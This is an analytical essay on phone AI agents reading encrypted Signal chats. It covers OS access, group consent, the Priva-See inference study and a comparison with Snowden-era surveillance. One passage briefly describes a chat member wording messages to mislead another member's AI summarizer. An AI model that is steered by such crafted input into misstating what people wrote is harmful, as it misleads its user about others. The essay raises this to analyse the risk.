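Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, set a stricter test, under which nobody except the sender and the intended recipients may learn anything about a message's content, not even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word. An AI summary of a chat therefore needs the same protection as the chat. They accept processing that happens entirely on a participant's own device but reject processing on a company's servers, even in sealed hardware such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, because its security depends on the hardware working as intended and not on encryption. Fully homomorphic encryption would let a server compute on a message without decrypting it, but they cite one company's estimate that running an average-sized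 language model this way would cost about $5,000 per word.

By this test, the same request to an agent could be acceptable or not depending on where it is processed. The text of a chat stays at the endpoint if Siri AI reads it and answers on the phone, but leaves if Siri AI needs Apple's servers. Users can't tell which will happen when they ask, so they can't tell whether a request keeps their chat end-to-end encrypted in the strict sense.

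### Why the wall between apps does not bind the operating system

Phones normally run each app in a sandbox, a closed-off area with its own files and memory, so a weather app can't simply open Signal's stored messages. An app must request permission to use sensitive data from outside its sandbox, such as the user's photos or location. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* that the operating system must display that request, because users have to be able to trust it. The maker of the operating system also decides which kinds of data need a request and how the request looks. For example, Apple requires developers to give a reason for the request, while Android doesn't.

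The operating system isolates apps from one another, so it can't be confined in the same way. It starts each app, gives it memory and draws its windows. Signal can ask the system not to let other software copy the screen, but Signal can't force the system, which draws the screen, to comply.

This arrangement worked reasonably well while Apple and Google mostly judged requests from other companies. With a phone agent, the company that guards the data also makes the agent that would use it. By changing a default, it can give its own agent access that no outside developer could get. According to CircleID, Google gave Gemini access to WhatsApp on Android by default in July 2025, and many users found out only from an email.

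### What an agent adds

One reply to the warning is that none of this is new. Activist Checklist's *Is Apple Intelligence reading my Signal messages?*, a guide to an earlier set of Apple's AI features, points out that the operating system "can always access anything on the screen". On this view, whether the information leaves the device matters more than whether an AI feature "reads" a message.

The reply is right about access, and operating systems have kept message text even without AI. In April 2026 it emerged that the FBI had recovered Signal messages from an iPhone's store of old notifications, even though the owner had deleted the app. John Davisson, deputy director of the American privacy group EPIC, argued in *CNET* (2026) that people who delete a secure messaging app reasonably expect their messages to be deleted too. Techlore notes that any iPhone app with message previews had the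 same weakness, and that Android also keeps notification text in local databases. Apple patched the flaw later in April.

But an agent changes what happens to the text after the operating system has access to it. The most basic change is that the system, which used to mostly just display chats, may now read them many times a day as part of a feature that its maker wants people to use. Knodel and colleagues consider a similar objection, that anyone can already paste a private message into ChatGPT. They agree that pasting doesn't violate encryption, but see two differences when the AI is part of the system. The service provider has promised not to process the content, and the disclosure is routine instead of one person's deliberate act. They were writing about AI features that a messaging company adds to its own app. Their point about routine disclosure also applies to Signal chats read by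 a phone's agent, but the one about a broken promise doesn't transfer well, since Apple and Google never made Signal's promise.

An agent also interprets what it reads. Going through years of stored chats by hand takes a long time, but an agent can answer a question about them in seconds. Green imagines a police force asking people's agents whether their owners cheat on their taxes. No officer would have to read the messages, and the police might describe the arrangement as protecting privacy. This is speculation, but it shows how much more useful a readable archive becomes once software can interpret it.

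Agents may also store what they see. Those that operate phone apps usually work from screenshots taken continuously during a task, which *PriMobiBench* (2026) describes as a persistent visual record. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) examines commercial agents with long-term memory, which may save personal details from an email or document that a user shares for an immediate task, such as drafting a reply, even if the user hasn't asked them to remember anything. Much of the text in such an email comes from someone else. Neither paper establishes that Siri AI or Gemini stores chats in this way.

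The last change is that the contents of the screen can leave the phone. A screenshot includes everything visible, so an agent that sends one to a server also sends things it didn't need. Shen (2026), in *CAPED*, calls this incidental visual privacy exposure. Shen built a filter for the phone that works out what a task requires and masks other private content before the image is sent. In a test with private details planted on the screen, the filter cut a weighted leakage score from 0.766 to 0.268, counting only the runs in which the agent completed its task. In a broader test, the filter made the agent somewhat less useful. The results suggest that agents can work with much less of the screen than they usually send, and that their makers can choose to send less.

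The reply refutes the claim that agents gave Apple and Google a new power to see what is on a phone, but it is a much weaker answer to the claim that agents make this power matter. The difference from an ordinary operating system is fairly small for an agent that runs on the phone, reads only when its user asks and keeps nothing, but it grows as agents depart from that design.

### Consent from the other people in the chat

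Each person in a chat controls only the settings on their own phone. Reuter gives the example of a family group that stops being private when Uncle Dieter has his AI assistant summarise it. He has presumably agreed to this, but his relatives haven't. They get no notice in the chat, and their own privacy settings make no difference, because the agent reads their messages on his phone. Signal's block would help only if it were enabled there. Whittaker describes this problem when she writes that captured data "imperils the privacy of all the participants in a conversation". It may be the strongest part of the warning, because it affects even people who have never used an AI agent.

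On 20 August 2026 OpenAI announced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read, summarise and send messages in Apple's Messages app on a computer. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, the digital security trainer Martin Shelton called this a "human trust problem" more than a technical one. He wrote that AI increases the risk but that "this problem has always been there", since anyone in a chat could always take screenshots and store them anywhere. In his view, privacy depends on whether the other person will respect it.

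That works well for a plug-in, which somebody has to install, but less well for something that comes with the phone. Taking a screenshot is a deliberate choice to copy a particular message, whereas someone who turned on Gemini's Device Assistance to set a timer has made no decision about their friends' messages, even though Gemini can now read the notifications that contain them. Even a careful and loyal friend can therefore expose a chat without knowing it. Anyone judging the risk would have to trust the friend, the friend's understanding of their own settings, and the company that made the phone.

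Connecting an agent to a messaging account can also expose the messages of people who had no part in that decision. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, found hundreds of control panels for Clawdbot, an open-source agent framework, exposed on the public internet, some without a password. CyberInsider reports that one operator had left the credentials for linking a device to a Signal account in such a panel, so anyone who found it could have added their own device and read the messages. Clawdbot isn't a phone agent, and the fault was in the setup rather than the idea of an agent. Still, everyone who had written to that account was exposed, even though Signal's encryption worked as designed.

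People seem to recognise the problem when asked about it. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with WhatsApp group administrators about a tool that would help them write rules. Many felt they had no right to give an AI access to the group's data without members' consent. Administrators of large, formal groups were more open to giving access, under conditions. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), which looks at why LGBTQ+ people do or don't ask chatbots for personal advice, participants worried more about privacy when the question concerned a relationship. One thought asking for advice about intimacy would be "invading the other person's consent". Both studies report stated attitudes to other kinds of AI, and people who hold such views may still tap "Allow" on a phone's permission prompt.

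Even asking everyone for consent may not be enough. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes how one of its authors brought a personal AI agent named Liv into group chats with friends and family. The author's mother agreed to have Liv in the group, but nobody explained that the agent would process every message and image and might keep them in stores belonging to a single member. The paper concludes that "consent to presence is not consent to ingestion". Liv at least appeared in the chat under a name, so the others knew it was there, whereas a phone agent doesn't appear in the list of members.

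Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted systems stay off until a user turns them on. They also say a good design must handle group consent, but they don't work out how. Each member now decides alone, so the others have no say. If every member had to agree, though, one objection could stop a blind member from having an agent read the chat aloud. Signal could at least show a notice in the chat when someone's agent reads it, but only if the operating system sent Signal an alert.

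The other members may also want a say because AI summaries can misrepresent what they wrote, which is a separate problem from secrecy. Knodel and colleagues describe a group in which Alice relies on AI summaries of messages from Bob and Eve. If a summary misstates what Bob wrote, by accident or because Eve worded her messages to mislead the software, Alice may fall out with him over something he never wrote. She could check the original messages, but people use summaries to avoid reading them.

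### The arithmetic for a group of ten

If one member of a group chat uses an agent that reads it, the agent can see everyone's messages, so the risk grows with the size of the group. Suppose that each of ten members has a 10% chance of using such an agent, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If each member's chance is 20%, the figure rises to about 89%. For *n* members who each have a chance *p*, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

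The percentages in the table are illustrative and based on assumed rates of use. Nobody has published the real rate for any messaging app.

| Members in the chat | Each has a 2% chance | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 19% | 36% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 89% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% | more than 99% |

If a member knows that her own phone has no agent, the chance that at least one of the other nine phones has one is still about 61% at the 10% rate and 87% at the 20% rate.

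The assumption of independence probably makes the figures too high. Friends and colleagues tend to have similar phones and habits, so agent users will cluster in some groups. If nobody uses an agent in half of all ten-person groups, and each member of the other groups has a 20% chance of using one, the average is still 10%, but the share of groups with at least one agent falls from 65% to about 45%. The risk may be much lower than the table shows for a group of activists who have agreed to turn these features off, and much higher for a group of gadget enthusiasts.

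The chance that an AI assistant reads a chat also depends on the language its members use on their phones. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* reports that neither Siri AI nor Gemini's screen context supported Chinese as of 29 November. For a group whose members use their phones in Chinese, the chance from those two features is probably close to zero for now. On Signal, the new default block should lower the chance for other groups too.

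The calculation also treats an agent that reads one message because its user asked about it the same as one that goes through the whole history. On the other hand, the chance that an agent will read a given message keeps growing after the conversation ends. If someone keeps the chat on their phone and turns on an agent next year, the agent can read what the others wrote this year.

### The Priva-See study

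Radway and colleagues, a team led from Harvard University, provide the best recent evidence of how much an AI could learn from what is on a phone, both about its owner and about other people. To find out what advertising companies could do with the data that users already let apps see, they built the kind of system they thought such a company would build, called Priva-See, and tested it on 465 people's own phones.

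Participants installed an app and gave it access to their contacts, calendar, current location and photos, and on iPhones also their reminders. The app had no access to messages or email. It uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, and only ten photos. It selected photos that were likely to be revealing, and prioritised screenshots, favourites, pictures in folders with names like "private" or "secret", and pictures taken far from home.

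Two open AI models from Meta, both about two years old by then, ran on the university's servers and looked for sensitive information such as political views, diagnoses and relationships. A further step chose the five conclusions about each person that seemed most sensitive, specific and accurate. The whole analysis took less than three minutes on average. Participants then saw the five conclusions on their phones, rated them for accuracy and comfort, and read the model's reasoning. The researchers deleted the data afterwards.

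Participants rated 48.8% of the conclusions as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, 13.1% as somewhat inaccurate, 17.8% as extremely inaccurate, and 3.6% as neither accurate nor inaccurate. Some conclusions were banal, such as that a person owned a home in a suburb, but others were very specific. The system inferred that one participant had ADHD and took Concerta for it from a calendar entry celebrating two months on the drug. It extracted another participant's insurance policy number from a photo. About 8.5% of the conclusions concerned medical conditions, 4.5% religion, and 1.4% sexual orientation.

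Many of the system's conclusions were about somebody else. The participant was a subject of 70.3% of them, but 23.9% were about "you or someone close to you", 9.6% about family or a relationship, and 2.2% about a child. (A conclusion could fall under more than one heading.) A calendar entry with the name of one participant's sister-in-law and the word "ultrasound" led the system to discover that she was pregnant. The system concluded from a contact at a paediatric genetics clinic that a participant, or someone close to them, had a child with a genetic condition. One participant was uneasy about a conclusion about addiction recovery because it might reveal which acquaintances were in recovery. None of these people had installed the app or agreed to the study.

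Wrong guesses about income were the most common error, at 33.3% of the inaccuracies, and often came from treating anyone who lived in a rich area as rich. Wrong dates or times made up 18.7%. Another 11.9% were true of a different person. For instance, the system linked one participant to a horse, but the person standing next to the horse in the photos was their daughter. This counted as an error even though it was a correct fact about the daughter, which a stranger's software had taken from her parent's phone. The accuracy figures therefore understate how much information the system extracted about other people.

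In other respects, the figures may overstate the system's accuracy. It showed only its five best conclusions, so the figures don't measure how often the model was right about everything it considered. A claim about "you or someone close to you" covers many people, so it is easier to get right than a claim about one person. Participants judged the conclusions, and they may not have known the truth about their relatives and friends. Radway and colleagues compare their result with earlier research in which data brokers were right about people's gender and age bracket 24.4% of the time on average, but that was a different task with a different measure, so the comparison doesn't prove much. They also regard their accuracy as a lower bound, since a large company would have better models and far more data. This is plausible for what a company could learn in total, but a system that drew hundreds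 of conclusions per person would probably have to include weaker ones.

The participants came from an online platform for paid research in the United States. People earning under $25,000 a year made up 28.7% of them, compared with 8.2% of the population, which may have worsened the errors about income. People over 65 were underrepresented. About half of those eligible declined or didn't finish joining. They may have cared more about privacy than those who joined, although the participants' scores on a standard scale of privacy concern matched those in earlier studies.

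After seeing the conclusions, people became less comfortable giving apps any of the four main kinds of data, especially photos, and 52% said they would change how they grant permissions. They may have exaggerated to please the researchers, as noted in the paper, and nobody checked what they did later.

### What carries over from advertisers to phone agents

Priva-See's designers told it to look for secrets, and it was not a phone agent. Someone who asks Siri AI to add an appointment to a calendar hasn't told it to do that, and nothing in the study suggests that Apple or Google uses its agent to list users' illnesses. Priva-See also sent its data to a server immediately, whereas Siri AI's index stays on the phone. The study's results can't be used to estimate how often phone agents harm people.

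If models from 2024 could find a pregnancy in a calendar within three minutes, the models in current phones and data centres can very probably do at least as well. Phone agents can also reach much richer material. In Priva-See, private conversations were visible only in screenshots that the user had saved. These screenshots turned up in 1.3% of the conclusions, and one of them revealed that somebody had sent the participant a flirtatious message. An agent that reads the chats themselves would have far more to go on, and in a group chat other people write most of the text.

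Other studies suggest that AI models can infer private information from limited material. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model inferred private attributes of 891 Facebook users from more than 435,000 impressions of ads they were shown. It could do this from a single browsing session, without long-term tracking. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites earlier research in which leakage of private information built up over repeated interactions, which matters for an assistant that people use every day and that remembers past conversations.

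This makes consent harder, even for the phone's owner. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what an AI could infer from short pieces of ordinary text, and the participants did only slightly better than chance. A user who lets an agent read a group chat may know roughly what the messages say, but few users will foresee what the agent could infer from them about the other nine people.

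## Whether the comparison with the Snowden revelations holds

Tiwari's one-sentence comparison and his warning about governments together form an argument that the danger is greater than the one Snowden exposed. In this argument, billions of devices can watch their users all the time and see more than the intelligence agencies gathered in 2013. A government could demand that material from the technology companies without needing to break encryption or plant malware.

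The sentence Skai.gr published is about the devices and only implies that they hold rich data. The argument depends on that data, because a billion phones that revealed almost nothing about their owners wouldn't make the NSA's work look like a joke.

### What the 2013 documents revealed

People often remember the revelations as a single vast programme. There were several, and they differed in what they took and from whom.

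By 2013 the EFF had spent seven years arguing in court that the NSA was collecting ordinary Americans' communications in bulk, which the government would neither confirm nor deny. In early June, as Richman recounts in *Privacy's Defenders Podcast* (2026), the film-maker Laura Poitras and the journalist Glenn Greenwald missed a board meeting at the EFF's offices because they were in Hong Kong meeting Snowden, who had thousands of secret documents.

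In its first story, on 5 June, the Guardian reported that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, had ordered a division of the phone company Verizon to give the NSA the records of all its customers' calls every day for about three months. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

A day later, the Guardian and The Washington Post reported on PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained emails, chats, photos and stored files from nine American internet companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. The companies denied that the NSA had direct access to their servers. According to a later official account, the NSA sent a company identifiers such as email addresses, and the company had to hand over matching communications.

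The NSA and its British partner GCHQ also copied internet traffic from cables. The Guardian reported that GCHQ had tapped more than 200 fibre-optic cables and could keep the contents of messages for three days and records of who contacted whom for 30. Analysts searched intercepted traffic with a tool called XKeyscore, which collected at least 41 billion records in one 30-day period in 2012.

These figures count different things, so they can't be added together. A court opinion that the US government declassified in August 2013 gives a better sense of proportion. The NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law behind PRISM and some of the cable collection, and about 91% of them came from the companies.

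The programmes Snowden revealed had different outcomes. In January 2014 a US oversight board reported that it had found no counterterrorism investigation in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome. An appeals court ruled the following year that the phone records programme went beyond what the law allowed, and Congress replaced it with a narrower one, which the NSA abandoned in 2019. In 2017 the NSA stopped using its access to the cables to collect messages that merely mentioned a target, but nobody has announced an end to XKeyscore. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2021 that Britain's system of bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, though it didn't forbid bulk interception altogether.

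Section 702, the legal basis for PRISM, outlived the Snowden scandal. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes it as underlying many of Snowden's disclosures. The US government counted 89,138 targets under Section 702 in 2013. Its estimate for 2025 was 349,823, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The number of targets has therefore nearly quadrupled since Snowden exposed the surveillance that phone agents supposedly make look like a joke.

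### Billions of devices, watching constantly

Apple's and Google's operating systems run on billions of phones, but far fewer have an agent that can do what Tiwari describes, because such agents are available only on certain devices and in certain languages and regions.

The word "constantly" is harder to defend, because Apple says Siri AI reads the screen only on request, and Gemini may read it only when someone opens the assistant.

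Tiwari's comparison is easier to defend because it concerns what agents are able to do. An agent that can read the screen when its user asks can also read it at other times, and its maker could use a software update to change when it does so. The NSA, by contrast, had to tap a cable or send a company an order, and it saw only the traffic that passed through those points.

Operating systems could already copy anything on the screen in 2013, when Snowden made his revelations. If that ability alone dwarfs what he revealed, it already did then. Agents have made reading the screen routine and added software that interprets the text. This is a real change, but a smaller one than if billions of phones had suddenly gained the ability to spy on their users.

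"Spy" is an odd word for a phone that reads a chat to answer its owner's question, though it makes sense from the point of view of the other people in the chat.

### Whether the data is richer

A phone agent can see more than a list of calls. PRISM is a much closer comparison because it gave analysts the full text of emails and chats, along with attached photos. In 2013, the NSA was already collecting all three kinds of data in Politico's story (messages, photos and emails) from internet companies.

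The best case for Tiwari depends on what happened after the Snowden revelations, and it is more precise and stronger than the joke about 2013. WhatsApp didn't encrypt messages end to end in 2013. It finished turning that on for everybody in April 2016, using Signal's method, and governments could no longer get the text of a large share of the world's private conversations from the company that carried them. When a grand jury subpoenaed Signal in a criminal case in October 2026, Signal could provide only the date an account was created and the date it last connected. If a phone agent's maker kept a copy of what the agent read, a government could again get the text from a company, and the main technical gain since Snowden would be lost for that chat.

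Agents can also see things that never reached PRISM, such as a banking app, or a message that somebody typed and then deleted.

The volume of intercepted data used to give people some protection. GCHQ could store the content it collected from cables for only three days, and someone had to decide what was worth reading. Phone agents nearly remove the storage problem, because each phone keeps and indexes its own user's material, but that doesn't give anyone else access to it. An agency with a copy of the cable traffic could search it as one collection. A billion separate indexes are no use to the agency unless it can search the phones themselves or make the companies gather the contents.

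Software that reads on a government's behalf also makes the older kind of surveillance more powerful. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to be using AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, including to map relationships and identify targets. The evidence is piecemeal, drawn from leaks, procurement requests and the agencies' own boasts, and the group acknowledges that it had to make inferences. If the group is right, today's version of the NSA's cable collection would be more powerful than the one Snowden described. Comparing the phone agents of 2026 with the analysts of 2013 makes little sense without accounting for AI's effect on this older surveillance.

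### The cases compared

| | Phone-records order | PRISM and cable collection | Phone agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects | The NSA, from phone companies | The NSA and GCHQ, from internet companies and cables | Apple's and Google's software, on the user's phone |
| Content or records of contact | Records only | Both | Both |
| Number of people | Millions of Americans | 89,138 targets under Section 702 in 2013, plus their contacts; many more people's traffic crossed the cables | Billions of phones run the operating systems; fewer have an agent |
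| Secrecy | Secret until June 2013 | Secret until June 2013 | The companies advertise the features, but users can't see where each request goes |
| User's choice | None | None, except to avoid the services | Settings on one's own phone; none for the others in a chat |
| Legal basis | A reading of the Patriot Act that an appeals court later rejected | Section 702 in the US; interception warrants in the UK | The user's agreement with the company, within privacy law |
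| Proven use by the state | Yes | Yes | Not established |

The agents surpass the surveillance Snowden revealed in the number of devices and, because of encryption, in the kind of content they can reach. Tiwari's comparison is weakest in the last row, which he would fill with compelled access.

### Demands for data on company servers

The 2013 revelations support him on this point. Under PRISM, the NSA didn't have to break encryption or put malware on a target's phone, because the companies had readable copies of the data and the law obliged them to hand those copies over. Governments have also sought data from operating system makers that other companies' apps generate. In December 2023, Senator Ron Wyden revealed that governments had been demanding push notification records from Apple and Google, which relay notifications for nearly every app. Apple said the US government had forbidden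 it to disclose this.

A demand can produce only what the company has. Apple already has photos, email and device backups, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that Apple lists all of these among the things a foreign-intelligence order can require. The agent may add its own history and the transcripts of users who opted in to improving Siri. If Apple keeps its promise about Private Cloud Compute, a demand for past requests there would produce nothing. Google keeps what people ask Gemini by default, so a demand to Google would produce much more.

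In an American criminal case, investigators probably need a warrant for this sort of material. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the 1986 Stored Communications Act protects people's prompts to an AI service and its answers. For more than twenty years, courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications, even with only a computer at the other end, and have counted search queries as their contents. Prompts and answers seem similar. Federal investigators seemed to agree when they cited the act in a warrant application for ChatGPT records, though Pfefferkorn admits that they may just have pasted in the usual wording. If her reasoning is right, the act should also cover text that a phone agent sends to a server with a request.

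Three months after her lecture, the Supreme Court strengthened that position in Chatrie v. United States, decided on 29 June 2026. Police had asked Google which phones were near a robbery. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the court held that obtaining a person's phone location data from Google is a search under the Constitution, so police need a valid warrant. The vote was 6–3 (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't share private information with third parties, and so with the government, "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Asking an assistant about a message is arguably one of those things. But the case was about location, and the court left lower courts to decide whether a warrant covering everybody near a place can be valid. Pfefferkorn had already predicted years of litigation over how the ruling would apply to AI, because many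 lower courts read the court's last big decision on digital privacy narrowly.

These protections mostly belong to the account holder. American courts have generally held that the sender of a message loses most of their constitutional claim to its privacy once it arrives. A woman whose sister's phone agent uploaded their chat would probably have no standing to object to a warrant for it.

An EU regulation adopted in 2023, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over electronic evidence. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve any order for content. The regulation covers only data the provider already stores when the order arrives, and it doesn't require anyone to decrypt anything. Member states remain responsible for national security, so the powers of their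 intelligence services differ from country to country.

### Section 702 at the end of 2026

Section 702 is the more important law for people outside the United States who use American services. It was the basis for surveillance of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence draw up the rules for choosing targets and searching the results, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves them for up to a year, and the government then directs companies to assist.

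Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that orders and directives already in force bind the companies until they expire. Until then, the FISA court can hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply, and the companies keep their protection from lawsuits. Since the court reportedly gave its approval in March, collection can continue until 17 March 2027. If Congress hasn't acted by then, the agencies will generally have to apply to the court for each target and show probable cause to believe that it is a foreign power or an agent of one.

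Few people in Washington seem to expect that. When the law lapsed, Michigan Public (2026) reported a government figure that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from this collection. In November, members of both parties wanted to restore the law before the new Congress took office, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. The EFF and more than 25 other groups objected. As of 18 November, negotiators hadn't decided whether the bill would include it.

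Congress is mainly arguing about Americans whose messages the agencies collect because they wrote to a foreign target. The FBI can search the collected data for these people without a warrant. By its own count, it made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The civil liberties groups want a judge to approve each one. anoni.net points out that even if the groups win, the agencies could still search the data of people outside the United States without a warrant.

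Tiwari's warning is strongest for foreigners. If the NSA targeted someone in Athens and Google held her Gemini history in readable form, the agency would not need a warrant, new legal powers or new technology to get it. This is an inference from how the law treats email and photos.

### Data that stays on the phone

Apple can't hand over an index it doesn't have, even under a government order. To read the index, a government needs either the unlocked phone or malware on it. Tiwari thinks agents would remove these difficulties, but they remain for everything the agent keeps only on the device, so this part of his argument fails for that data.

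Governments do get hold of phones. The Freedom of the Press Foundation discussed a case that involved no phone agent, an American indictment of 15 people associated with a coalition of protest groups in Minnesota. The indictment includes more than 100 messages from over a dozen Signal groups. Martin Shelton of the foundation found no evidence that someone had broken Signal, and thought it far more likely that investigators had got into at least one defendant's device.

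American police need a warrant to search a phone, even after an arrest. Once they have one, they could find more if an AI agent has left data on the phone. Shelton recommends disappearing messages as protection in case somebody seizes a phone, but an answer in an assistant's history can outlast the message it was about. The FBI recovered deleted Signal messages from an iPhone's notification store because copies had similarly outlasted the originals, with no AI involved. This risk affects people whose phones the police seize one at a time, which is very different from mass surveillance.

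### Orders to start collecting

A government might also order a company to collect or keep data that it otherwise wouldn't. For phone agents, this risk matters more than any data now on a server, because the companies' current privacy terms wouldn't protect users from such an order.

Britain has used a power of this kind against Apple. A technical capability notice, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. Apple received one aimed at Advanced Data Protection, a feature that keeps the encryption keys for most iCloud data on users' devices so that Apple can't read the data. *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government wanted Apple to be able to provide the data in response to a warrant. Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025, and in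 effect seems to have complied by doing so. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government later limited its demand to users in the UK, and Apple went back to court.

For almost two years the government refused to acknowledge that the notice existed. Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) reports that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed it on 19 November 2026, a day before Signal's announcement. The claimants in the tribunal's *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) include Privacy International and Ben Wizner, who has been Snowden's lawyer in the United States. The tribunal hasn't yet considered whether the notice is lawful. According to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the parties are aiming for a hearing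 in the first half of 2027, and the notice's contents are still unpublished.

It is unknown whether Britain could use the same power to make Apple keep a copy of what Siri AI reads. Ordering Apple to stay able to open stored files is quite different from ordering it to record what appears on a screen. But a demand that Private Cloud Compute keep certain users' requests would resemble what Britain has already asked for, because both would require Apple to give up a design that prevents it from helping the authorities. The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings British courts must take into account, held in a 2024 case against Russia that forcing a messaging service to decrypt end-to-end encrypted chats was disproportionate because it would weaken encryption for everyone. That ruling should make the broadest orders harder to defend.

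American precedents are few and mixed. In the early 2000s the FBI got a court to order a company to turn its in-car emergency system into a listening device. A federal appeals court ruled against the FBI in 2003, but only because the eavesdropping stopped the emergency service from working. The maker of an AI agent might not have that defence, since the agent could keep working while it copied text. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI found another way in before any higher court could rule. Apple had objected partly that the tool didn't exist and that nobody should make it. A system that already reads screens on request would weaken that objection, because much of the tool would already exist.

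Courts can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025, an American judge hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. The requirement lasted until September. Although this was a private lawsuit, the order still overrode a deletion policy that users may have relied on.

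EU law restricts such orders more tightly. Since 2014, the EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly ruled against laws that make companies keep everyone's communications records, although it allows this for limited periods when a country faces a serious threat to national security. In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, even encrypted ones, to scan for child abuse material, but the member states left compulsory scanning out of the common position they agreed in November 2025.

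The strongest practical reply to Tiwari is that such an order is hard to hide and easy to fight when it affects everyone. The press reported Apple's British notice within weeks. Apple publicly withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain rather than secretly weaken it, and users in other countries could still turn it on as of 21 November 2026. A targeted order against a few hundred people would be much easier to keep secret, but it would also look less like what Snowden exposed.

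### Demands for AI records so far

Governments have started asking AI companies for people's conversations. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examines what was then the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who described some of his ChatGPT prompts and the answers. Investigators didn't know who he was, so they asked OpenAI for the account behind two of the prompts, and OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok.

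Pfefferkorn thought the OpenAI warrant was properly narrow, but she worries about wider ones that cover everyone who typed a particular thing. Such warrants for Google's location data grew to more than a quarter of all warrants the company received in the United States, until Google changed how it stored the data and could no longer comply. For a phone agent, the equivalent would be a demand to identify everyone whose screen had shown a certain message. A company could comply only if it kept the agent's screen readings on its servers. Pfefferkorn's general rule is that the authorities will come for any user data a company keeps.

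OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and its earlier half-yearly reports show how quickly the number of requests is growing. Content requests are for the conversations themselves, and non-content requests are for details such as who owns an account.

| Requests to OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
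| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The total rose about elevenfold in eighteen months but is still tiny relative to the number of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, involving 84 accounts, up from 17 accounts in the second half of 2024. The 84 accounts amount to roughly one for every ten million of the about 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI (2026) tells government agencies that its 2026 policy limits disclosure to valid legal process and emergencies that threaten someone's life or safety.

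Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, received two content requests in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It reports national security demands a year late, and for 2024 it says only that there were between 0 and 99. If an intelligence agency were collecting AI conversations under Section 702, the count of ordinary police requests wouldn't include it.

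In each of these cases, someone had typed something into a chatbot and the company had kept it. None involved a phone agent. The counts cover only OpenAI's and Anthropic's own services, so they don't show whether any government has asked Apple or Google for text that Siri AI or Gemini read from a screen. Judging by the counts, a government will probably ask for such text if the companies keep it.

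### An ability and a record of use

Snowden's documents mattered because they proved that governments were carrying out mass surveillance. Tiwari compares that actual surveillance, revealed in 2013, with what devices could do in 2026, and almost any possibility would look enormous in such a comparison.

Tiwari has a good case that the agents' abilities bear comparison with the NSA's, but so far he has none that they have been used for comparable surveillance. Agents on phones can read and interpret conversations that encryption has kept from the NSA's old sources, on more devices than any agency ever tapped. A government could exploit this on a large scale only if the companies stored the results, or if it could make them do so. Nobody has shown a state reading a single chat through Siri AI or Gemini, whereas the NSA took millions of communications a year through PRISM.

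Tiwari could fairly answer that nobody had proved the NSA's programmes existed either until Snowden leaked the files. Governments usually attach secrecy to such demands, as Apple found with push notifications and its British notice, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that there is none. But even before Snowden, the EFF had more to go on than what was technically possible. Its lawsuit drew on the whistleblower Mark Klein's account of a secret room where, he said, the NSA was copying internet traffic. Signal hasn't reported anything comparable from its examination of Android and iOS.

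The comparison supports a conditional claim about what phone agents could do. Tiwari's claim would have been better supported if he had said that they could undo much of the protection people gained after the Snowden revelations.

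## What Signal's block stops and what it leaves open

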